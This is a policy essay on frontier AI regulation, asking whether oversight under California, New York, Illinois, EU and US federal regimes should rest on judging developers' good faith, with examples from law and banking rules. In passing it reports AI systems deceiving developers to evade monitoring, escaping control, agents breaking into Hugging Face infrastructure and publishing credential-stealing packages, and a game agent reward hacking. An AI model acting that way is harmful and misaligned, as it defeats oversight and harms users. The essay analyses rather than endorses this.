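# Should AI Oversight Depend on Judging Whether a Developer Acts in Good Faith?

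## What AI regulators can check, and what they must take on trust

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments began to regulate them as a group only recently. California enacted a statute in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar ones. The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for the largest models. Since June 2026, the US federal government has offered American developers voluntary testing under a presidential order. Much of this law relies on the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will assess its own models for severe risks and limit those risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on that design.

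AI regulators can limit themselves to requirements that anyone could check, or they can also judge whether a developer acts in good faith, meaning that it is honest and sincerely tries to serve a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Bank supervisors and the officials who grant security clearances have long made such judgments. Whether AI regulators should do so too depends partly on how much they would miss by checking only those requirements.

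Suppose two developers file identical safety frameworks. Each promises to test every substantially modified model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that scores above a stated threshold. The first developer retests whenever its engineers have reason to think a model has become more capable. The second intends to follow only the wording. It splits one large upgrade into five small ones so that none counts as substantial, and when it does run the test, it gives the model little time and no tools, which keeps the score low. Both developers can truthfully report that they did what the framework requires, and a regulator who has only the two documents cannot tell them apart.

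### Why outsiders see so little

Many of the differences between the two companies are hidden from the public. Developers treat their training methods, data and unreleased models as trade secrets. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, including how companies acquire data, secure their models and test them before release.

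Developers also use new models inside the company before releasing them to the public. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points to evidence that models can reach dangerous levels of capability during this internal use. A regulator who first examines a model at release would miss any danger it posed before then.

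Test results need an expert reader. A model's score on a biological-weapons test depends on how the testers prompted it, what tools they gave it and how long they let it work. A low score can mean that the model is harmless or that the testers made little effort. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on a federal proposal from OpenAI, Khan (2026) still found no agreed method for measuring loss of control over a model, or even its cyber, chemical or biological capabilities. An inspector with inside access to every test log may therefore still have to judge whether the testers were trying.

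### Rules, standards and discretion

A speed limit is a checkable rule. A camera can establish that a driver broke it, whatever the driver's reason for speeding. "Drive carefully" is a standard, a general requirement. Someone decides what it requires only when applying it to a particular drive, given conditions such as fog and the state of the tyres. Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose among outcomes in a particular case. For example, an officer who stops a speeding driver may write a ticket or give a warning.

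Applying a standard does not by itself require judging character, since a court can find that a well-meaning driver drove carelessly. Officials are more likely to judge character when they have discretion, as when a police officer lets off a driver who seems honest. The equivalent in AI oversight would be a trust judgment, in which an official assesses how likely a developer is to act as promised when nobody can check, and treats the developer differently as a result.

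### The three state laws

States legislated on AI despite federal resistance. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* recounts how a December 2025 executive order threatened states with the loss of federal funds, and how several, including Colorado and Texas, narrowed or withdrew AI laws. California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

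California's law came first, and it is the only one of the three in force at the end of 2026. Its ideas come from the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for something better grounded. They proposed "trust but verify": companies publish what they do, and outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and an incident-reporting system give others a way to test those accounts. None of the report's eight principles has officials decide which developers deserve more trust. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the new bill, rewrote it in July 2025 and explicitly tied it to that approach in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

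The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bill addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

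Some of the duties are clear, and anyone can check online whether the required documents exist. A large developer must post its framework on its website. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must post the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, the intended uses and summaries of its risk assessments.

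It is harder to check whether the documents are accurate. A large developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, but only someone inside the company can compare the document with the practice. A developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and again only someone inside can tell whether it has. California has no inspectors for this purpose, so it relies mainly on the employees who manage these risks for information about the companies. The act forbids retaliation against them for taking evidence of a violation or a catastrophic danger to the attorney general.

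The developer decides the rest for itself. It defines the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and chooses the safeguards. Its framework must describe how it determines when a model has changed enough to require a new report, which is where the second developer in the example cheats. It may also redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Khan, commenting on similar wording in OpenAI's proposal, calls these categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything." California's legislators seem to have known how much they were leaving to developers, since their findings include the sentence "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

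Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class. A company commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework, so it can lower its legal exposure by promising less. ARI criticizes the state laws for not guaranteeing that the framework is adequate.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they brought the act into line with California's law. The text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies California's thresholds and most of its duties but is stricter in places. A developer must describe its practices "in detail".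 It must also report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. This closes a gap in California's law, where the clock starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, so a slow investigation delays the deadline. The maximum penalty is also higher, at $3 million for repeat violations.

New York also differs in who oversees developers. The legislature placed the oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and gave it power to write further rules. Developers must register with the office and pay its running costs. The office is still small, and its first full-time hire was reported in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI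 Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the office had opened registration and the attorney general had set up a separate unit to enforce the law. Neither body is required to decide whether a developer's framework is good enough, though a bill introduced in the State Senate in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would have the office set minimum standards.

Illinois goes furthest toward verification. It is the first state to require an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Registration begins in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework and the audit requirement don't take effect until January 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the findings.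 The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. A redacted copy goes on the company's website and to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

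Khan objects that the audit in OpenAI's federal proposal would test a company only against its own framework and would not examine its redactions. The Illinois audit also covers the limits on redaction and the ban on misleading statements. But the auditor still checks only for compliance, so a company that sets weak thresholds and always observes them would likely pass.

### Europe and the federal programme

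Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the European Union's AI Act with the California and New York laws as regimes under which developers generally assess and disclose their own risks. As adopted in 2024, the European act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, access to the model. None of the three state laws gives a state agency the power to demand such access. But the European requirement for sufficient mitigation is a standard, and the developer is the first to judge what meets it.

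The federal programme, by contrast, gives the government close access to models but does not oblige developers to take part. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not define "trusted partner". It explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, though ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

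| Regime | Visible from outside | Checkable only with inside access | Left to the developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | Framework, transparency reports, reasons for material changes | Compliance with the framework; incident reports within 15 days | Danger thresholds; what counts as a substantial modification; how often to send the state summaries of internal-use risk |
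| New York (from January 2027) | As in California, plus a public list of registered developers | Compliance with the framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Danger thresholds; what counts as a substantial modification |
| Illinois (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York, with a yearly auditor who has that access | Danger thresholds; choice of auditor |
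| EU AI Act, largest models | A public summary of training content | Model evaluations, security, incident handling | First view of which risks matter and what mitigation suffices |
| Executive Order 14409 | Very little, since the benchmark is classified | The model's cyber capabilities | Whether to take part at all |

The two developers from the example would look the same in the first column and quite possibly in the second, but differ in the third. All three states require a developer to report an incident if, outside a test, a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Suppose this happens at both companies. The first developer files a report. At the second, a manager writes a memo concluding that the increase in risk was not material, and the company files nothing. If the memo ever reaches the attorney general,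 an employee will probably have brought it. The attorney general, who alone may sue, then has to decide whether the memo records an honest mistake or a pretext.

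## What "good faith" means and what officials would be judging

An attorney general who obtains the memo about the deceptive model has to settle the fairly narrow question of whether the manager believed the memo's conclusion. People who ask whether an AI company is "trustworthy" usually want to know much more. They may be asking whether its statements are honest, whether it sincerely tries to serve the purpose of the rules, whether its staff are competent, whether it has incentives to be careful, or whether it has behaved well so far.

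A company can have some of these qualities without the others. It might explain openly and accurately how it avoids a rule, which is honest but shows no interest in the rule's purpose. It might badly want to keep its model away from people who build biological weapons but not know how to run the tests. Capable, well-meaning staff may work for investors who will withdraw their money if the next release is delayed. A clean record can also be weak evidence, because a developer that promised to withhold dangerous models may never have built one.

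Good faith means only honesty and sincere effort. Trustworthiness is the likelihood that a developer will keep its promises when nobody can check, and it also depends on competence and incentives. Past conduct is evidence about all of these.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is one person's response to another, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person being trusted. She thinks people should judge whether someone is trustworthy before trusting them. Bernard Madoff's investors trusted him even though he was defrauding them.

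O'Neill also asks what exactly one trusts somebody to do. She would trust a schoolteacher she knows to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. A regulator could likewise trust a developer to report security breaches promptly but not to choose its own danger thresholds, a difference that a single rating of "trustworthy" would hide.

In her talk, O'Neill looks for competence, honesty and reliability. Her earlier lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), adds motivation and explains why such judgments are hard. Untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, because a fraud fails if everyone can see through it. In daily life, people learn who is trustworthy from repeated dealings with each other. Institutions are more opaque and their expertise is hard for outsiders to understand, so outsiders depend on indirect evidence such as audits.

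Officials can find better evidence of good faith than a company's account of itself. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it makes itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without asking questions. An AI developer could make itself vulnerable in a similar way by letting an outside evaluator publish findings without the company's approval. An official could learn more from that offer than from a statement of values, because it would be risky for a company with something to hide.

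### California's exception for honest mistakes

Lawyers use "good faith" in two senses. Subjective good faith is honest belief, even if the belief is foolish. Objective good faith is reasonable conduct, meaning what a careful person in the same position would have done.

California's SB 53 uses both tests for whistleblowers, according to the bill summary on CalMatters' website. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for an employee who "believes in good faith" that there is a danger or violation. An employee who reports to the attorney general needs "reasonable cause to believe" it to be protected from retaliation. An engineer with only a hunch could use the internal channel but would need firmer grounds to be protected when reporting outside the company.

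The act bans misleading statements, including those about catastrophic risk, but California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. Suppose a developer announces that a model scored below its danger threshold, then discovers that the testers had set up the test wrongly. If the staff believed the score and had checked the setup as competent testers would, the exemption should apply. If nobody had checked, the developer would probably be liable even though the staff honestly believed the score. An attorney general who can prove carelessness therefore doesn't need to prove what anyone believed.

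Legislators added the exemption by amendment, and a California State Assembly analysis lists it beside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption is narrow and does not cover large developers' failures to report incidents or breaches of their own frameworks, which California (2025) also penalises. If the incident in the memo was reportable, the manager's honesty would not exempt the company. It would mainly affect whether the attorney general sued, and for how much.

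Neither legal sense of good faith requires trying to serve a rule's purpose. A lawyer who finds a loophole may honestly believe that using it is lawful, and may be right. California's exemption depends on honesty and care, and a company can meet both conditions while doing its best to defeat the act's purpose.

### What the European Commission promises signatories

European officials have gone further in tying how they treat developers to how much they trust them. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The code comes closer than California's law to requiring sincere effort. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* quotes the drafters as stressing that signatories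 should interpret their commitments in light of the commitments' purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) promised "increased trust" to companies that signed the code, because they would be transparent about what they were doing. The AI Office, which supervises these developers for the Commission, would focus on checking whether signatories followed the code. Companies that did not sign would have to show in other ways that they complied with the law. They might also face more requests for information and access to their models, because the office would know less about them.

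That is a trust judgment, but it has little to do with character. The Commission says it asks more of non-signatories because it knows less about them. A signature is weak evidence of sincerity, since a company may sign to attract less scrutiny and can withdraw at any time. A refusal is also weak evidence of bad faith. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta declined to sign in July 2025, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that it thought went far beyond the act. A company could raise those objections because it believes them or because they are convenient.

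The Commission has also used the words "good faith". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code acknowledges that signatories might need time to carry out every commitment. It says the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat those that fell short at first as having broken the code, and would consider them to be acting in good faith. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines omits "necessarily" and ties this leniency to the year that began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office did not have to examine anyone's motives, because it presumed that signatories were acting in good faith. It also gave up very little by being lenient, since the Commission could not take enforcement action during that year.

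The year of leniency ended when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission still describes technical dialogue with developers as a "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. But the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. He calls the earlier approach "very cooperative". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman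 told developers to get "their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models.

Signatories keep an advantage if the Commission fines them. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a developer that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", and it must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. The guidelines stated only that the Commission "may" do so.

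### Four developers

A developer's staff may believe in their safety framework and still carry it out badly. They might run the biological-weapons test for months with a setting that makes the model refuse every question, and sincerely report the low scores. O'Neill has friends somewhat like this, who are competent and honest but whom she would not trust to post a letter because they forget. In California the false reports would not be exempt if a reasonable tester would have noticed the fault, and in Europe the Commission could fine the company for negligence. Officials could impose either penalty without doubting the staff's sincerity. That sincerity matters more to what happens next, because a company that wants its test to work will probably repair it once somebody points out the fault, and may need expert help more than a threat.

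A cynical developer that never breaks a rule is harder to deal with. The Institute for Law & AI describes how this could happen in California. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, but they decide which assessments to conduct. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly. Even if it does so on purpose, it makes no false statement and misses no deadline, so the attorney general has no violation to punish. An official could believe everything the company reports and still expect it to avoid looking for problems.

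The institute would change the rule to require developers to report every quarter on each category of catastrophic risk. Under the present rule, an official who suspects the company can do little more than ask further questions. The official may also be wrong, because a developer that makes little internal use of its new models would have less to assess.

The third case is a developer that openly weakens its framework just before a release. Suppose it has promised to withhold any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous skills. A week before launch, its new model scores 60. The company raises the limit to 70 and launches. Because California allows 30 days for publishing the change, the public may read the reasons only after the model is out. The company has not lied and has kept every promise in force on launch day, but anyone who relied on the old limit has lost its protection.

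Whether that company acted in good faith depends on why it moved the limit. If the test was a poor measure of danger, a higher limit could be consistent with the framework's purpose. But the company may just have wanted to launch. An official could look for doubts about the test that staff recorded before the score came in, and for times when the company tightened a limit even though this delayed a product. Publishing the change is weak evidence of good faith, because the law requires it. If the published reason is false, though, the company has probably made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can act on that.

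Good faith is also a quality of individual people, who may leave the company. Philosophers have written mostly about trust between individuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though Clark (2024) is a thesis that partly examines whether and how a business could be trustworthy. Suppose an official relies on a chief executive who always volunteers bad news, and the board replaces her. The company's incentives and competence may not change much, since its investors and competitors are the same and most of the testing staff may stay. But the official no longer has evidence that the company's leader is honest, because that part of the company's good record was hers.

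If officials trust a developer because of its chief executive, they need to reassess that trust when the chief executive is replaced. They would have more reason to keep trusting the developer if their judgment rested on a safety committee with real powers that the new chief executive could not dissolve. Officials therefore need to record why they trust a developer, or they will not know when to repeat the assessment. Bank supervisors deal with part of this problem by assessing individual managers as well as the bank.

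### Four uses of a trust judgment

An official might use a judgment about a company's trustworthiness to decide whether it may operate, how closely to inspect it, how to interpret an ambiguous rule or what penalty to impose. Evidence that is good enough for one of these decisions may be nearly useless for another.

Deciding who may operate requires the strongest evidence. The official has to predict how a company will behave for years, with models that do not exist yet, and a mistake either shuts out a careful developer or lets in a dangerous one. Sincerity matters less than competence, incentives and lasting internal controls, because sincere developers can be careless and their leaders can leave. None of the three state laws makes permission to develop AI depend on such a judgment. Choosing "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409 is a similar decision on a smaller scale, because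 it determines who gets early access to a model. Officials can also exclude a company without doubting its good faith. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that an appeals court upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from parts of its supply chain while accepting that the company had no bad motive.

Officials can use weaker evidence to decide whom to inspect, because wrongly suspecting a company takes only some staff time on both sides, and the inspection itself may correct the mistake. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers began, so the Commission has to choose its targets. It would help to know how much damage a failure at each company could do, how much the office already knows about the company, and whether the company's past reports turned out to be accurate.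 Misplaced trust is harder to correct than misplaced suspicion, because an official who inspects a trusted company less will also learn less about whether it deserved the trust.

The same difficulty affects a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, under which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor them instead of imposing sanctions. That would give companies a reason to report. But the AI Office would have to know that a company had reported everything, and company reports are one of its main ways of learning about incidents.

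When a rule is ambiguous, officials have to separate what it means from whether a particular developer honestly believed its own reading. The meaning should be the same for every developer, regardless of character. The EU's duty to report a "serious incident" shows how the two questions can be confused. Legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems, and it covers deaths and serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI explains that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would leave out many cyberattacks. The Commission's non-binding guidelines, however, include serious cybersecurity breaches.

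OpenAI told the AI Office about an incident in July 2026 in which its models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It did not report an incident from May, in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. An official trying to tell an honest reading of the law from a convenient one would want documents from the time. These might show when the company adopted its reading, whether it asked the AI Office for advice, and whether it stuck to that reading when it was inconvenient. The manager's memo would be one such document.

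An official setting a penalty looks back at a particular act and needs to know who knew what and when, whether the company told the regulator promptly, whether it repaired the damage, and whether it had done the same thing before. Predictions about the company's future leaders or investors have little bearing on how much it was to blame. The company also needs a chance to contest the evidence. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A prompt confession might reduce a company's fine but still give the AI Office good reason to inspect it more closely the following year.

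## How strict must checkable rules be to withstand loophole-seeking?

Quarterly reports, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes, would close the gap in California's rule on assessing internal models. If legislators could close every gap this cheaply, officials would rarely need to ask whether a developer acts in good faith. The argument that they cannot goes like this:

1. A checkable rule relies on something measurable that stands in for the rule's purpose.
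2. A company that wants to defeat the purpose will look for cases where the two come apart, and will find some.
3. Officials can close these gaps only by making the rules broader or more numerous.
4. Broader and more numerous rules burden harmless conduct and go out of date.
5. Honest developers therefore pay for rules that officials made strict because of dishonest ones.

Most of this is sound. The weakest step is the claim that officials can close gaps only by writing broader rules or more of them, because tax authorities have found another method.

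### Proxies and purposes

LawAI's article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes its central term from AI research. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. A similar problem arose in AI in 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, which were easier to measure than racing well, and it learned to drive in circles collecting the same bonuses without finishing the race.

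Some rules cover too little. LawAI gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union planned missiles that would come down before completing a circuit of the Earth, so they did not count as being in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on better wording until 1979. Other rules cover too much. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it applied to ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

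Rules can develop gaps even when nobody is looking for loopholes. In 1992 the US Congress wrote detailed royalty rules for digital music recorders, expecting people to buy digital tape machines, and left out recordings stored on computer drives. Listeners moved to computers and MP3 players, and the rules were obsolete in less than six years.

In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), the legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied creative compliance, which means deliberately meeting the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their accounts, and the law defined a subsidiary mainly by share ownership and control of the board. Companies therefore set up entities that they controlled in practice but that fell outside the definition, and put debts there. With a more precise definition, their lawyers would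 have known more exactly what to avoid.

US export controls on computers show how long a government can keep using a measure that buyers can get around. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", meaning machines capable of more than 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, and the government raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion. By then buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the same measure until 2006.

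The US government acted faster on AI chips. After the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold modified versions of two of them that fit the limits. The department banned the modified chips a year later. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the new line, she would "control it the very next day." Nvidia designed another chip to fit, and the government didn't require a licence for it until 2025.

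Nvidia had a large market to lose. Companies have much less reason to look for loopholes when obeying the law is cheap, as it is in California, which mostly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents. If the state could delay a release for months, a way around the law might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Making a rule stricter therefore also gives companies more reason to evade it, so a mild rule that has worked well may stop working if it is made much stricter.

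### Patching a compute threshold

California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is a proxy for dangerous capability. Suppose three developers stay outside the law's scope in different ways. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the legal thresholds.

The first developer stops training at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25. That would cover this model, but also models from six other companies that nobody had worried about. The next developer could then stop at 4.9 × 10^25.

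Another developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its main training run and later adds 3 × 10^25 to improve the model's programming. The total is above the line, but a law that counted only the main run would miss it. California's act already counts a developer's later training. Later training by somebody else is harder to handle. Suppose a hospital downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 10^22 of its own so that the model can read medical notes. If the law adds the two together, the hospital becomes a frontier developer after contributing less than a hundredth of one percent of the computing. If the law ignores outsiders' training, a developer can stay under the line by leaving the last stage to a partner. The European Commission's guidelines set the limit for such modifications at a third of the original computing, but a partner could stay just under that limit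 too.

The last developer finds a more efficient method and trains an equally capable model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations. It may never have thought about the law. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that developers will come in under any compute threshold this way. The cost of training a simple image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. As methods improve, a threshold stops covering some dangerous models, and it also starts to cover more harmless ones as computing gets cheaper.

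Legislators could replace the compute threshold with a score on a test of dangerous capabilities. But then every developer would have to run the test to find out whether the law applied to it. If this cost 300 small developers $200,000 each, they would spend $60 million in total, perhaps to find two dangerous models. A developer could also keep its score low by testing badly. Regulators would then need a better test. Gasser et al. (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap* that this usual response treats each failure as a local technical problem, and that the pressure on developers to score well will spoil the next test too.

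| Change to the law | What it newly covers | Who else pays | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the line to 5 × 10^25 | The model at 9.5 × 10^25 | Six companies with harmless models | A model at 4.9 × 10^25 |
| Count all later training | The model with 3 × 10^25 added | The hospital | Training by a partner, if the law exempts small additions |
| Use a capability score instead | The efficient small model | 300 small developers that must test | A dangerous model with a badly run test |

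Officials can spare the hospital by not enforcing the law against it, but then the outcome depends on their discretion more than on the rule. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to break a website's terms of service, which would cover hundreds of millions of people. A federal appeals court rejected that reading partly because "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". An overbroad AI law would similarly leave officials to decide which developers to pursue, and they might well decide based on whom they trust.

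The EU's AI Act allows for corrections more openly. The developer of a model above the act's threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. Both decisions require judging the model but not the developer's character. Another possibility is to apply the law to whole companies, for instance by their research spending, instead of counting operations for each model.

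### When rules cost more than standards

A legislature could avoid the patching by requiring adequate safety measures and leaving officials to decide later what was adequate. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, explains when such a standard is cheaper than a rule. The government works out what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas under a standard, companies and their lawyers have to predict what the law requires, and an official or court has to decide it each time.

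Rules therefore cost more to write and less to use. If a rule costs *D* more to write and saves *s* per use, it recovers the extra cost after *D*/*s* uses. For example, a detailed testing rule that cost an extra $10 million to develop and saved $50,000 per use would break even after 200 uses. A speed limit would be used that many times within minutes. If ten frontier developers each made ten relevant decisions a year, the testing rule would take two years to break even, and the tests might be obsolete by then.

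This favours standards for much of AI safety, but the calculation is incomplete. Rules have another advantage in Kaplow's analysis, which is that people follow the law better when they can easily find out what it requires. Standards also let companies game the law in a different way. A developer knows better than an official what a safeguard would cost, so it can exaggerate the cost when the official decides what is reasonable.

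Long rules are not always wasteful. Kaplow (1997) suggests in an encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules*, that complexity may be unavoidable where taxpayers devise schemes to avoid tax, and may even save money if it deters those schemes. A company won't pay lawyers to design a scheme it knows will fail.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite was more sceptical of detail. His article *Rules and principles* (2002) argued that precise rules make the law more certain in simple, stable fields, but not in complex ones that change quickly and involve a lot of money. There, each rule acquires exceptions, and the exceptions acquire rules of their own. A company with good lawyers can pick the combination that suits it, so nobody can predict the outcome from the text. Braithwaite had some evidence from nursing homes, where Australian inspectors with 31 broad standards agreed with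 one another more than American inspectors with hundreds of detailed ones. The Americans could not check everything, and different inspectors checked different things.

AI is complex, fast-changing and lucrative, so Braithwaite's argument should apply to it. But the Australian inspectors could walk around the homes and talk to residents, while an official who applies a broad standard to a developer's published framework sees far less.

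Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) took this problem into account in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommended that governments start with high-level principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, and add more specific rules over time, though a few requirements could be specific from the start. Meanwhile, regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers complied, and governments would urgently build up their regulators.

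They made seven assumptions and accepted that an approach with more rules might be better if these were wrong. Two of them were that the risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are new. Both still look right, since Khan found no agreed way in 2026 to measure even the main dangerous capabilities. But reporting deadlines are now settled enough for California and New York to state them in days and hours. Developers still seem best placed to invent safety practices, because they have the models and most of the engineers. Competition also still gives them reasons to spend less on safety than the public would want.

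The assumptions about regulators are harder to reconcile. Schuett and colleagues thought that regulators had limited expertise and information, but could judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules. Regulators still have these limits, and it is doubtful that offices as small as the European Commission's evaluation unit or New York's can closely judge the practices of several developers. The three state laws don't require regulators to do so. These laws resemble an approach that starts from principles, but they lack the close oversight that was supposed to accompany it.

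The last assumption was that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. They can certainly afford lawyers, but a vague reporting duty can still leave the regulator uninformed. For example, uncertainty about what counts as a "serious incident" may have contributed to OpenAI's failure to report its agents' attack on the Ruby registry to the AI Office.

### Thirty pages to 616

Bank regulators have tried for decades to make a simple rule precise. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for how much of its own money a bank must have to absorb losses. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England reported that the first Basel agreement, from 1988, had 30 pages, the second, from 2004, had 347, and the third, from 2010, had 616.

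The first agreement sorted assets into a few classes and required the same capital for everything in a class. A loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one, so banks could sell the safe loans and keep the risky, better-paying ones. The second agreement measured risk more finely and let large banks use their own statistical models. Haldane and Madouros estimated that the number of calculations needed to work out a large bank's capital ratio rose from a handful to more than 200 million.

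They then compared about 100 of the world's largest banks, using figures from just before the 2008 crisis. A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total assets, with no adjustment for risk. This ratio helped to distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, while the more complex risk-weighted ratio did not. One reason was that the risk-weighted ratio depended on thousands of estimates from short periods of data. It also gave banks many opportunities to make their assets look safer.

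The comparison is weaker evidence against detailed rules than it seems. Most large European banks faced no binding leverage limit before the crisis, so they had little reason to manipulate their leverage ratios. If a leverage limit had been the only rule, banks could have met it while holding riskier assets, and the ratio might have predicted failure less well. The third agreement requires banks to satisfy both measures, which makes either one harder to game. The page counts also grew partly because banks had lobbied to use their own models, not only because regulators were closing loopholes.

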